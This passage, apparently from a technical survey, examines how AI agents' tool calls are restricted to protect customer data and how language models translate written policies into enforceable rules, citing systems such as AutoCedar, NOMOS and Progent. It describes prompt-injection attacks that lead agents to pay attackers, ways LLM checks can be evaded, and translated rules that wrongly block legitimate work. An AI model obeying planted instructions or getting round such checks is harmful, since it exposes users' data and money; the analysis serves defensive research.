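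**Approved release.** A person or a fixed rule can allow specific data to leave. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites earlier work that classifies release rules by what leaves, who may release it, where and when. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, an approval covers one exact call and doesn't change the data's label. If a supervisor approves an email with customer 4812's refund date, the agent can't change its text or address, and the next email needs a new approval. Frequent requests could lead supervisors to approve without reading.

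Both *Agent libOS* and *SafeFlow* (2026) let a language model supply evidence for blocking a release, but don't let it authorize a release by itself. That seems right for an export ban, since instructions planted in a message could influence the model that reads it.

**Finer labels.** Software can label smaller pieces of data instead of everything the agent has read. FORGE's own policy labels arguments, and *GIF* (2026) labels individual tokens of text. GIF then estimates how much each labelled token influenced the output. A small influence needn't block a message, but the estimate can be wrong, so the company would trade some certainty for fewer refusals.

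APPA can also keep a customer's record from the main agent. A temporary copy of the agent reads customer 4812's record and returns one answer from a fixed list, such as "refund sent" or "card expired". With eight possible answers, each reply reveals at most three bits of information. Even this small amount is information about a customer, so APPA treats the answer as releasable only if the policy explicitly allows it.

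These exceptions made a large difference in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests. Across 20 simulated office scenarios and three models, APPA completed between 88% and 90% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 600 runs. Without the suggestions APPA gives the agent after a refusal, one model's score fell from 88% to 35%, and without the temporary copies it fell to 56.5%. The team wrote both the scenarios and the system, so other companies' tasks may be harder.

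### When the model paraphrases

Suppose customer 5077's record contains "payment declined, insufficient funds", and the agent emails another customer that "someone on your street is short of money". A scan for the original words would find nothing, but FORGE's graph still blocks the email because the model had the record in its input when it wrote the sentence.

The same caution makes labels spread. The graph can't distinguish a paraphrase of the record from a sentence about opening hours, since the model wrote both after reading the record. A system with finer labels has to work out which parts of the input influenced each sentence, and paraphrasing makes that harder.

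A model can also check what the text means. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a manager's agent asks a personal agent when its owner is free. The first draft of the reply mentions doctor's appointments and a failed client pitch. A Datalog rule uses a language model to check whether the text gives reasons for the owner's absence, and blocks the draft because it does. The second draft gives only the times. The rest of the rule is fixed, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that cleverly worded text could get past the model's check.

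Tracking also doesn't cover what people do with data after reading it. If Dana reads the record on her screen and types a summary into her own email program, the summary won't carry the record's label.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used valid credentials to copy customer data from hundreds of companies. The credentials were access tokens stolen from Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot connects to its clients' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export data, which they searched for passwords and cloud access keys. It estimated that more than 700 organizations may have been affected. Cloudflare, one of them, reported that the attackers took the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

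Most of the rules in this section would not have applied to this attack. The attackers called Salesforce directly, so a gateway in front of a company's own agents would not have received the requests. The data went out in responses to read requests, which have no `to` field to compare with a list of destinations. Data-flow tracking follows what an agent does with data after reading it, and no agent was involved.

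A ban on export tools could have worked if Salesforce itself had enforced it by refusing bulk exports to a chatbot that didn't need them. A destination list could have worked if it had instead listed the network addresses from which each token was valid. Salesforce could also have scanned responses for access keys, though that wouldn't have protected ordinary customer details.

A read limit fits this case better than most export rules. At 50 customers an hour, a thief could have copied at most 12,000 customers' records with each token in ten days (50 × 24 × 10). That would still be a serious theft, but there would have been days instead of minutes to notice it. Restricting each token's data scope to the records the chatbot needed would have reduced the loss further. Both rules would have had to apply at Salesforce, where the stolen tokens worked.

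### Legal limits on cross-border transfer

A company's export ban is different from a law about sending data abroad. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, allows transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area only under certain conditions, such as an EU decision that the destination country protects data adequately or a contract with approved terms. The support agent would break the company's ban by emailing a record to a stranger in the same city, even though this transfers nothing abroad. If it copies a record to an approved vendor in another country, it may break the law while obeying the ban.

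The US Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, limits transactions that give certain countries, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule states its own thresholds:

| Kind of data | Counts as bulk above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
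| Other "omic" data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Listed personal identifiers | 100,000 people |

The count covers the preceding 12 months and adds together all transactions between the same American company and the same foreign recipient. If the data includes several kinds, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The text specifies much more than "Never export customer data" does, including the threshold, the time period, what to count and how to group transactions.

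An API check could keep the count. Suppose the agent sends one foreign vendor the card payments of 900 new customers a month. The total is 9,900 after eleven months and passes 10,000 in the twelfth. Dogwood couldn't detect this, because its window is limited to 24 hours and its history to one session. The company would need a separate log of customer ids for each recipient, kept for a year. The log would also have to include files that employees send by hand, since the legal total isn't limited to what agents send.

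The other conditions depend on facts that a tool call rarely contains. The thresholds count US persons, including citizens living abroad and anyone in the United States, but a customer record may contain only a billing address. An email address doesn't show whether one of the six countries owns half of the recipient's company. The kind of data can also be hard to determine. Names count as listed identifiers when they appear with device identifiers, but not when they appear only with email addresses. The rule also covers anonymized and encrypted data, so removing the names from sensitive data doesn't exempt it.

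The rule prohibits selling bulk data to these recipients but allows some vendor, employment and investment agreements that meet security requirements. It also covers access, so a company can fall under the rule when a contractor in one of the six countries views records on a dashboard, even if the contractor receives no files.

The company's lawyers could classify each recipient and contract in advance and store the results in a table. The API check would then look up the recipient and compare the count with the right threshold. If a listed vendor changed owners, the check would keep using the old classification until someone updated the table.

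## Turning written policies into rules with language models

Researchers were building software to turn written policies into enforceable rules two decades before AWS offered such software for agents. Those tools handled short, regular sentences well but struggled with conditions and with connecting a rule's words to a company's systems.

### Before large language models

IBM's SPARCLE was a research tool for organizations that hold personal information. An employee typed privacy rules in English, and the tool parsed them into code for an enforcement program. According to the project team's account, *Usable Privacy and Security For Personal Information Management*, IBM collected customers' requirements in 2003 and had a working prototype of the writing and translation parts in 2005. The team still had to make it easier to match the words in a rule to a company's data fields and applications,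 and it left the remaining parts of a commercial product to later research. In *Evaluating Assistance of Natural Language Policy Authoring*, Vaniea, Karat and colleagues tested whether syntax highlighting would help people write better rules. The participants liked it, but their rules were no more accurate.

Another approach was to restrict the English that policy writers could use. Shi and Chadwick (2011), in *A Controlled Natural Language Interface for Authoring Access Control Policies*, built an editor that accepts only sentences that fit its templates. The writer first declares the terms ("Manager, staff and guest are roles") and then grants permissions ("Guests can read the company profile"). Twenty university students and staff wrote the same policy with this editor and with a graphical one. Among first-time users, the English policies scored 28% better for correctness, the share of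 a reference policy's elements that the user got right. But people kept typing sentences that fit no template, which the editor highlighted and dropped. The editor didn't yet support complex conditions, and its permission templates only grant access, so "Never export customer data" would fit none of them.

Text2Policy, described in *Automated Extraction of Security Policies from Natural-Language Software Documents* (Xiao, Paradkar and colleagues, 2012), instead looked for access rules in existing software documents. A parser finds the subject, verb and object of each sentence. A dictionary then groups verbs that mean the same thing, and a set of patterns picks out the sentences that are access rules. For example, the program turns "An HCP should not change a patient's account" into a rule that denies health workers (HCPs) permission to update patient accounts. Tao Xie, one of the developers,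 said this is much easier than understanding text in general because access rules use a limited number of phrases (NC State, 2012).

The documents contained 927 sentences, of which 141 were access rules. Text2Policy flagged 142 sentences as access rules, 126 of them correctly. In a larger set of 241 access rules, it extracted 208 correctly. Many of its errors involved phrases that narrow a rule, such as "with an e-mail name in the med.example.com domain". The support company's phrase "with an open ticket" also narrows a rule, so Text2Policy might well have turned the second rule into one that allows access to all customers. It also couldn't extract "if" conditions, and it ignored the order of rules.

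People using form-based editors can lose conditions in the same way. *SoK* (Jayasundara, Arachchilage and Russello, 2023) gives the example of an administrator who wants to let Bob use a computer between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. If the form has no place for the hours, the administrator may leave them out and give Bob access at all times. The three researchers reviewed 49 publications and concluded that automated translation was not reliable enough to use without an expert checking the result. The need for an expert probably explains much of why these tools did not spread. A company still needed someone who could read the formal rules, add the missing conditions and connect each rule to its systems, and that person could have written the rules directly.

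### AWS's pipeline

Language models can cope with conditions and unfamiliar phrasing, so the writer no longer has to keep to templates. AWS's translator for Dogwood takes a policy document, the tools' schema and lists of the content checks and identity facts that rules may use. AWS recommends removing background and reasons from the document first, because the tool translates everything and doesn't summarize. It then works in four steps:

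1. **Split** the document into single rules, each about a specific tool or set of tools.
2. **Set aside** the rules that Dogwood can't express.
3. **Translate** the remaining rules, using the names in the schema.
4. **Validate** each result with Dogwood's compiler. If the compiler rejects a rule, its error messages go back to the translator for another attempt, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The user receives a list of validated rules, each beside the sentence it came from, and a list of the sentences the tool set aside.

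Splitting a policy into separate rules can change what it allows. One of AWS's examples permits refunds only during business hours and only up to $2,500, and AWS's translation keeps both conditions in one permit rule. If a translator made a separate permit rule from each condition, a $10,000 refund at noon would go through, because it satisfies the business-hours rule and a request needs only one matching permit. Two separate forbid rules, one for refunds outside business hours and one for refunds over $2,500, would be safe, since either one can block a refund.

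The second step comes before translation because, according to AWS, a rule that Dogwood can't express might otherwise become one that passes validation and enforces the wrong thing. How many of a document's rules pass this step depends on how the document is written. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract rules from policy documents and assess whether a test could decide compliance with each one. The model classified 86% of the rules from the US health privacy regulation as testable, but only 33% of those from the EU's AI Act. Their definition of a test includes inspecting logs and documents, so a check on API calls alone would cover fewer rules.

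AWS's description contains worked examples but no figures for how often the translations are right.

### The three rules, worked by hand

What follows is an illustration based on AWS's description, not output from its tool.

To turn "Read no more than 50 customers an hour" into a rule, the translator first has to decide which tools "read" covers. `get_customer` takes an id, so a rule can count ids. `find_customers` takes only a query, so a rule can count searches but not the customers they return. A careful translator would split the policy into a part for each tool and set the search part aside. For `get_customer`, it could produce a rule that counts different customers or one that counts repeated reads of a single customer. Both would pass validation because both use a real tool and a real argument.

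**"See only customers with an open ticket."** The schema has no field for tickets, so this sentence belongs on the list of rules set aside. Suppose it gets through anyway, and the translator writes a condition on `context.input.ticket_status`. The compiler rejects the rule because no such field exists, and the error message goes back to the translator. The next attempt might be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
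  action == Action::"find_customers",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input.query like "*open ticket*"
};
```

This version is valid because `query` is a real argument that contains text. But it only requires the words "open ticket" to appear in the search, which the model writes, so the retry fixed the error without enforcing the original rule. If the company adds an `open_ticket` field to the schema and has an interceptor fill it in, the translator can write the rule properly.

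No tool has "export" in its name, so a language model translating the policy "Never export customer data" has to infer which tools it covers. If the model forbids only `create_report`, which sounds closest, the agent can still send customer data with `send_email`. If it forbids both tools, the agent can't reply to customers. Either version would pass validation. A manager comparing the rule with the original sentence might notice that `send_email` is missing, but only if they know it can carry customer data.

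### What the compiler can check

A translation can succeed in three respects. The rule can parse, it can refer to tools and fields that exist, and it can mean what its author meant. Suppose the company wants to limit how many different customers an agent reads in an hour, and the translator produces one of these four versions:

| Translated rule | Parses | Names real tools and fields | Means what the company meant |
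|---|---|---|---|
| Has a missing bracket | No | Not checked | Not checked |
| Counts calls to `read_customer` | Yes | No | Not checked |
| Counts repeated reads of one customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counts different customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The compiler rejects the versions with the missing bracket and the invented tool, and accepts the other two. It would also accept a limit of 500. Even a better compiler couldn't check the rule against the written policy, because its only inputs are the rule and the schema. AWS says this clearly and leaves the document's owner to judge whether the rule matches the document's meaning.

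### Prose2Policy

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, report how many rules get through each stage of a similar pipeline. It produces rules in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent. A language model first decides whether a sentence is an access rule, replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for and splits compound sentences. It then extracts six parts. For "The support agent may see customers with an open ticket to answer their questions", they would be:

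- decision: allow
- subject: the support agent
- action: see
- resource: customers
- condition: with an open ticket
- purpose: to answer their questions

The software checks these parts against the organization's lists of valid values and stops if the subject, action or resource is missing. Otherwise the model writes a Rego rule that denies by default. A style checker and the compiler examine the rule. The pipeline then generates positive tests, which are requests the rule should allow, and negative tests, which are requests it should refuse.

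Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran 485 access rules from an existing research dataset through the pipeline.

| Stage | Rules remaining | Share of all 485 |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 485 | 100% |
| Accepted as access rules | 389 | 80% |
| Compiled | 371 | 76% |
| Passed the positive test | 305 | 63% |

Their main result, a compile rate of 95.3%, covers only accepted rules. The pipeline had already rejected 96 sentences as too ambiguous, although an earlier tool had classed all of them as access rules. Rejecting an ambiguous sentence can be the right decision, but a person then has to deal with it.

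The compiled rules did better on negative tests, passing 98.9% of them. This is weak evidence, because in a system that denies by default, a rule that permits nothing passes every negative test. The positive tests are more informative, and 82.2% of the compiled rules passed them. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute the failures mainly to badly generated tests. Their comparison somewhat supports this, since the positive pass rate dropped to 62.1% when a fixed program wrote the tests instead of a language model. But if the pass rate depends that much on how the tests are written, it isn't a good measure of the rules.

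The tests also come from the same six parts as the rule, so they can miss the same errors. If the model overlooks "with an open ticket", the rule permits access to every customer. The positive test requests some customer's record and expects to get it, so the rule passes. A negative test with the wrong user or the wrong action would pass too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognize this risk and plan to generate the tests separately. They also warn that translating the same sentence twice can produce different rules, so a company should store the rule it has reviewed and not generate it again.

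Datla and colleagues tested their extracted rules more independently, by comparing them with rules that people had written from the same passages. With the small model GPT-5-mini and a second pass in which a model criticized and repaired the rules, the system scored 0.98 out of 1 for finding the right passages. The contents of the rules had an average similarity of only 0.39 to the human-written ones. Two people can word the same requirement differently, so this score doesn't mean that most of the contents were wrong. But the conditions, which the older tools lost, scored only 0.43.

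### A generator and two critics

Mondl and colleagues add a check on meaning to the loop. They give a language model the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions, the written policy and a Cedar schema that a program builds from the tools. The model, Gemini 3 Pro in their experiments, writes a set of Cedar rules, which two critics then examine.

The hard critic is ordinary software that checks the syntax and schema, looks for rules that conflict or have no effect, and returns errors to the generator for up to three retries. The soft critic is a language model that compares the rules with the original text using a scoring guide. A second model call verifies its judgment. Both calls use Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same family as the generator, so the critic may repeat the generator's errors on unclear sentences.

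The rule set's notes record a mistake that syntax checks could not catch. The medical policy forbids marking an order as "stat" (to be done immediately) unless the user has said it is urgent. An earlier rule blocked every stat order, including those the user had asked for, so Mondl and colleagues replaced it with one that checks for the user's request.

Mondl and colleagues tested the rules on MedAgentBench, the medical-records tasks for which Hong and colleagues had created an 88-rule policy and hand-coded checks for 23 of its rules. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent through Cedar and counted how many contained a call that their rules would block. They used three sets of recordings, each covering 300 ordinary tasks. In the first, the agent sent raw web requests to the records system. In the second, it used a separate tool for each kind of request, and in the third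 it used those tools with the hand-coded checks switched on.

| Agent's tools | Runs that tried to write data | Of these, blocked | Other runs | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw web requests | 89 | 89 (100%) | 211 | 2 (1%) |
| Separate tools | 84 | 79 (94%) | 216 | 94 (44%) |
| Separate tools with handwritten checks | 86 | 85 (99%) | 214 | 82 (38%) |

The figures for runs without a write are the totals minus the published counts for runs with a write. They are surprising because Mondl and colleagues say that runs without a write cannot be blocked. But several of their rules apply to reads, including the cap of 50 results per query and a rule that blocks every call after a tool returns an error.

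### What a high block rate shows

Mondl and colleagues treat the blocked runs as evidence that their rules catch violations the 23 handwritten checks missed, even in runs where those checks found nothing wrong. This reading is partly fair. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing anything. Two of the Cedar rules enforce this, and each fired 416 times, more than any other rule. If the agents wrote to medical records without asking, they broke the policy.

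But these were ordinary tasks, and many required the agent to write something. A single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked 100% of the writing runs in every set, so it would have scored at least as well as the whole translated policy. The rules also blocked 100% of the writing runs in a separate set of tasks designed to manipulate the agent into breaking the policy. Because the rates are so close, the test gives almost no evidence that the rules can distinguish a harmful write from a legitimate one.

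A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. A live agent might have restated the patient's name, asked the doctor to confirm and then completed the task, in which case the rule would have worked as intended and added one message. Or the agent might have given up. Mondl and colleagues state that they measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often. Someone would have to run the agent with the rules in force and count both completed tasks and violations to find out which happens.

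Even the claim about coverage is difficult to check. The policy has 88 rules according to the main text but 56 points according to the appendix, which marks 19 Cedar rules as coming from it. Those 19 may cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten checks, but the paper doesn't show which rules correspond to which checks. The block rates also include blocks by other Cedar rules, which Mondl and colleagues had a language model copy from the code of Hong and colleagues' server to make the comparison fair.

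One of the copied rules shows how two valid rules can combine badly. It blocks any order for a medical service with a priority other than "stat", and it fired 280 times. The rule from the written policy blocks "stat" unless the user has said the order is urgent. The agent therefore can't order a routine test for a doctor as either "routine" or "stat", and can get past both rules only by leaving the priority blank. The hard critic's search for contradictions wouldn't necessarily find this, because an urgent order satisfies both rules.

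Part of the policy's meaning also depends on code outside the Cedar rules, which neither the syntax check nor the schema check covers. The urgency rule reads a field called `user_specified_urgency`, which a separate program fills in by searching the user's messages for words such as "rush", "hurry" and "right away". Cedar's tools can confirm that the field exists and contains true or false, but not that the value is correct. If a doctor writes "no need to hurry", the program may well set the field to true, and the rule would then let the agent mark the order as stat.

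## Whether the translated rules say what was meant

A translated rule is correct if it gives the same answer as the written policy on every possible request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this test mutual entailment. Software can run the test on two formal rules, but not on a formal rule and a sentence, because a sentence rarely defines exactly which requests are allowed. "Read no more than 50 customers an hour" allows different calls depending on how it is read, so someone has to choose a reading before software can compare it with the translated rule. If a language model chooses, the result is only probably right.

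The paper proposes easier goals but describes them all as unsolved. Developers could define words such as "sensitive" before translating, restrict the prose or the rules to forms that are easier to compare, or find a bound on how far a translation can differ from its source.

### AutoCedar: a target approved in small pieces

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) divides the comparison of the translated rules with the plain-language policy between a reviewer and a program. The reviewer, a person or a language model, approves short formal statements, each made from one sentence of the plain-language policy. The program combines the approved statements into a target and proves that the finished Cedar policy meets it.

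Their example is a musician who shares an album through a web app. Band members may download any track, the producer may also download any track, and no one may download a track under embargo. The app refuses any request that the policy doesn't describe. AutoCedar processes the text in five steps:

1. **Vocabulary:** a model proposes the types, attributes and actions that the rules need, such as a track's album and the album's band.
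2. **Structure:** the model works out how the sentences combine. Band membership and being the producer are separate ways to get a download, and the embargo restricts both. If the text doesn't say whether its list of permissions is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.
3. **Conditions:** the model writes each sentence as a short Cedar condition, such as `principal.isProducer`. The reviewer sees it in plain English beside the original sentence.
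4. **Target:** ordinary code combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings.
5. **Policy:** the model writes the full policy, and a solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a formula) compares it with the target.

A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a bound on what it may allow. Let F be the requests in any floor, C the requests within every ceiling and P the requests that the policy allows. The policy passes if F is contained in P and P is contained in C:

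```
F ⊆ P ⊆ C
```

In the example, F contains band members' and the producer's downloads of unembargoed tracks. The list of permissions is complete, so C is the same set and the policy must match it exactly. If the list were incomplete, only the embargo would limit downloads. A fan's request to download an unembargoed track would then be in C but not in F, and the policy could allow or refuse it.

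The solver looks for a request that breaks one of these conditions. When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, the solver returned a counterexample in which the producer, who isn't in the band, downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar passes a counterexample like this to the model and instructs it to tighten the policy. If the policy refuses a request in a floor, AutoCedar instructs the model to loosen it. In a run on the requirements for a conference-management system, the first draft stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted, and the second draft passed all 79 checks. The model can't change the target, and if it hasn't produced a passing policy after 20 attempts, AutoCedar returns none.

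Models do this last step well, so most of the difficulty is in getting the target right. On a benchmark of 221 tasks with ready-made targets, GPT-5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both produced a passing policy every time, in fewer than three attempts on average. When AutoCedar builds the target, the step isn't necessary, because the floors joined together already form a passing policy.

### How often AutoCedar matched the intended policy

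Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 cases. In each case, a program compiled the correct policy from a structured description, and a language model rewrote the description as prose. AutoCedar and direct translation both started from this prose and the same schema, and both used GPT-6 Luna. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) for direct translation.

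AutoCedar didn't finish three of the other cases. In the remaining 19, its policy passed every check, but the target was wrong. In 17 of these, a floor included requests that the correct policy refuses, so the policy had to allow too much to pass. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with human reviewers, so it isn't known how many of these mistakes a person would catch.

Real policies are also less explicit than the prose in these cases. A second test used three existing collections of requirements, and each method had to produce its own schema for them. A schema that doesn't include tickets, for example, can't express a request that depends on a ticket.

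| Collection | Requests | Direct translation: expressible | Of these, correct | AutoCedar: expressible | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration (IBM) | 67 | 47 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| Conference management (CyberChair) | 41 | 17 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Health records (iTrust) | 208 | 189 | 51 | 181 | 179 |
| Total | 316 | 253 | 109 | 270 | 268 |

Direct translation could express slightly more of the health-record requests than AutoCedar because it used broad actions and generic resources. But it got most of the decisions wrong because those broad terms lost distinctions the rules depended on. AutoCedar was almost always right about the requests it could express, but it couldn't express 46 of the 316.

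### What a reviewer can miss

Serious mistakes are easiest to miss in the vocabulary. In the album example, a model could give each user a role and translate "band members" as `principal.role == "band member"`, which would let a member of any band download the album. In the actual run, the model linked each track to its album, each album to its band and each band to its members, so only that band's members could download it.

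Both versions are valid Cedar. If the reviewer approves the role version, AutoCedar builds the floors and ceilings from it, and the solver confirms that a policy open to every band meets the target. Vatsa and colleagues say no later check can detect this.

The support agent's `open_ticket` field could contain a similar mistake. If the company meant only Dana's own tickets, a reviewer would have to notice that the field doesn't refer to her.

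AutoCedar also has no target for actions that the document never mentions. Cedar refuses those by default, but if the model adds a rule permitting one, such as `create_report`, no floor or ceiling will reject it. AutoCedar does little to check read limits either. For a rate limit, it confirms only that the condition names a counter and a threshold, so a rule that counts calls would pass even if the company wanted to count different customers.

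### NOMOS: rules that cannot work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, start with the more basic problem of whether each translated rule can work at all. NOMOS turns a written policy into rules for a policy engine that makes no language-model calls. It has four passes:

1. **Parse** splits the policy into clauses.
2. **Extract** uses a language model to match each clause with the tools it covers and a condition from a fixed list. NOMOS repeats this five times and eventually drops rules that only a minority of the runs produced.
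3. **Resolve** checks each candidate rule against the tools' arguments and two tables prepared by a person. One lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and the other lists the arguments that each condition reads.
4. **Materialize** writes out the surviving rules with their source clauses, and reports every repair and rejection.

Yu and colleagues applied NOMOS to the airline and shop policies from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Under the shop's policy, the agent must authenticate the user at the start of a conversation by looking up their ID. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past this point. NOMOS repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the rule's list of blocked tools.

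| Fault | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Requires the user's confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a tool that doesn't exist to satisfy its condition | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

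These percentages include repeats of the same rule from different runs. After NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped minority candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate extraction with all the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 final airline rules and 3 of the 5 final shop rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better translator doesn't remove the need for the checks.

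A faulty rule can also let everything through. In AgentDojo's office tasks, a rule meant to block email to unknown recipients never blocked any, because it read an argument called `recipient` and the email tool's argument is `recipients`. With several such faults in the rule set, 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.3% without rules. None succeeded after Yu and colleagues added a check for this fault and recompiled the policy. Cedar's validator should catch the same mistake.

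NOMOS checks each rule separately for this kind of deadlock, so two rules can both pass and still block all progress if each one covers the tool that would satisfy the other.

### Violations before and after

Yu and colleagues measured violations against separate rules written by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop. They counted only calls that change data.

| Policy | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS |
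|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 calls (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Shop | 188 of 611 calls (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |

The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, and a stronger one might break fewer rules even without NOMOS. The violation rates without NOMOS also depend on how one reads the requirement for the user's confirmation. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, those rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the rates with NOMOS are 2.6% and 5.3%.

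NOMOS refused 226 of the airline agent's attempted changes, and the agent made only a third as many changes as it did without NOMOS. The share of airline tasks that it could complete three times in a row still rose from 23% to 37%, because many of the blocked changes would have spoiled the task. On the shop tasks, single-attempt success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

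Of the 40 violations left at the shop, 21 were of two clauses that NOMOS had not turned into rules. A missing clause goes unnoticed unless someone compares the rules with the whole document.

The handwritten rules shared one of NOMOS's mistakes. Under the airline's policy, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but basic economy passengers can still move to a better cabin on the same flights. Both NOMOS's rule and the handwritten rule blocked this upgrade. When Yu and colleagues replayed both sets of rules over the recorded airline runs, the handwritten rules matched all 228 of NOMOS's refusals. They found the mistake only when they had a language model judge a sample of refusals against the full policy and then checked its answers against the transcripts. Two translators can easily misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct translation than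 it seems.

### Replaying old calls to find wrongful refusals

A rule can also work as written but forbid the wrong thing. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule passed all of NOMOS's structural checks, but it prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

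Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an unprotected agent. In the runs where the agent had completed its task, they counted how often each rule would have refused calls to each tool. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). The same condition applied to `resume_line`, a tool for restoring a customer's phone service, where it was correct and would have refused none of 44 calls. The company should therefore remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it for `resume_line`.

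They flag any combination of rule and tool that refuses at least 90% of these calls. None of the airline or shop rules reached 90%, although one would have refused 5 of 6 airline bookings. Most refusals of this kind happened because the agent had made several changes after a single confirmation. A live agent could have asked the user again.

A replay can also miss a problem. The airline's confirmation rule covered a tool for sending travel certificates, but no successful run had used that tool, so the replay did not test the rule on it. A company would have to write test cases for legitimate calls that are rare in its logs.

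### Progent and the cost of stopping attacks

Progent, another system for restricting agents' tool calls, can derive its rules from the user's request instead of a company policy. A language model writes new rules for each task and updates them as the agent works. Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS and this version of Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same agent model for both.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
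|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Most of the attacks that got past Progent involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month". That request doesn't name an account, so a rule derived from it can't restrict who receives the money. NOMOS's rule came from a written policy and allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or has dealt with before. It blocks payments to the attacker's account however the user phrases the request, but it also blocks payment of a legitimate bill if the account number appears only on the bill.

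The comparison favours NOMOS somewhat. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it after a confirmation clause interfered with ordinary tasks. The 16 ordinary tasks are too few to show that NOMOS completes more of them than Progent. In tests on AgentDojo by Progent's own developers, completion of ordinary tasks fell much less, from 79.4% to 76.3%, while successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The 0.0% for NOMOS also excludes 8 runs, out of 288, in which a planted instruction led the agent to pay someone already in the user's payment history.

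NOMOS's effect on legitimate work varied widely among AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. It reduced completion by 5 percentage points for travel, 8 for banking and 22.5 for office work. For workplace chat, completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Chat tasks often involve something the agent has to find by reading, such as an article a colleague posted, and the rule treats it the same way as a link planted by an attacker.

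The support agent would have the same problem. If Dana asks it to tell a customer when a refund will arrive, the email address comes from the customer's record, not from Dana. A rule that accepts only addresses the user has named would block the reply, while one that compares the address with the one on the ticket would allow it.

### What a solver can prove about Cedar rules

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes the tools AutoCedar uses for its comparisons. They turn Cedar rules into formulas that cover every possible request, which testing can't do. If the analysis reports that a property holds, it holds for all requests (soundness). If it reports a failure, at least one request breaks the property (completeness). Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that small mistakes in the formulas can silently undermine both guarantees and are hard to find by testing, so Cedar's developers must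 write a machine-checked proof for each new analysis.

The tools are most useful when someone edits a policy. They can show whether the new version allows the same requests as the old one, more, fewer, or allows some new requests while refusing some old ones. In AWS's example, a photo app lets users view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits this rule into three that look equivalent to it: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and no one may view private files. The analysis shows that the new version is less permissive, because the ban also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into an `unless` clause on the image rule makes the two versions equivalent.

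An edit can also make a rule look stricter while allowing more. In another example from AWS, a rule gives a discount on bulk orders unless they contain limited-edition products. Someone then adds a second condition to the exception, limiting it to orders of more than 200 items. A limited-edition order of 73 items, which the original rule excluded, now gets the discount.

Such a proof compares one formal rule with another. If the old version misstates the written policy, an equivalent new version does too. The solver also assumes that the facts in a request, such as the value of `open_ticket`, are correct.

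### Why the proofs don't cover most read limits

The limit "no more than 50 customers an hour" depends on earlier calls, and InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support such conditions. AWS created Dogwood as a separate language partly to keep proofs possible for ordinary Cedar policies. The company therefore can't use a solver to check whether an edit to its Dogwood read limit has changed the number of customers an agent can read.

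The company can still keep some guarantees for its other rules if it uses history only in forbid rules, which can only take permissions away. If the solver proves that the ordinary Cedar rules never allow a report to be sent to an outside address, adding a read limit can't allow it. A proof that the rules always allow some request would no longer hold, because the limit might block that request.

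If an interceptor counts the customers and a Cedar rule compares the total with 50, the solver can analyse the rule but not the counting code. In either case, the company has to test the count by running sequences of calls.

### Trial runs that log without blocking

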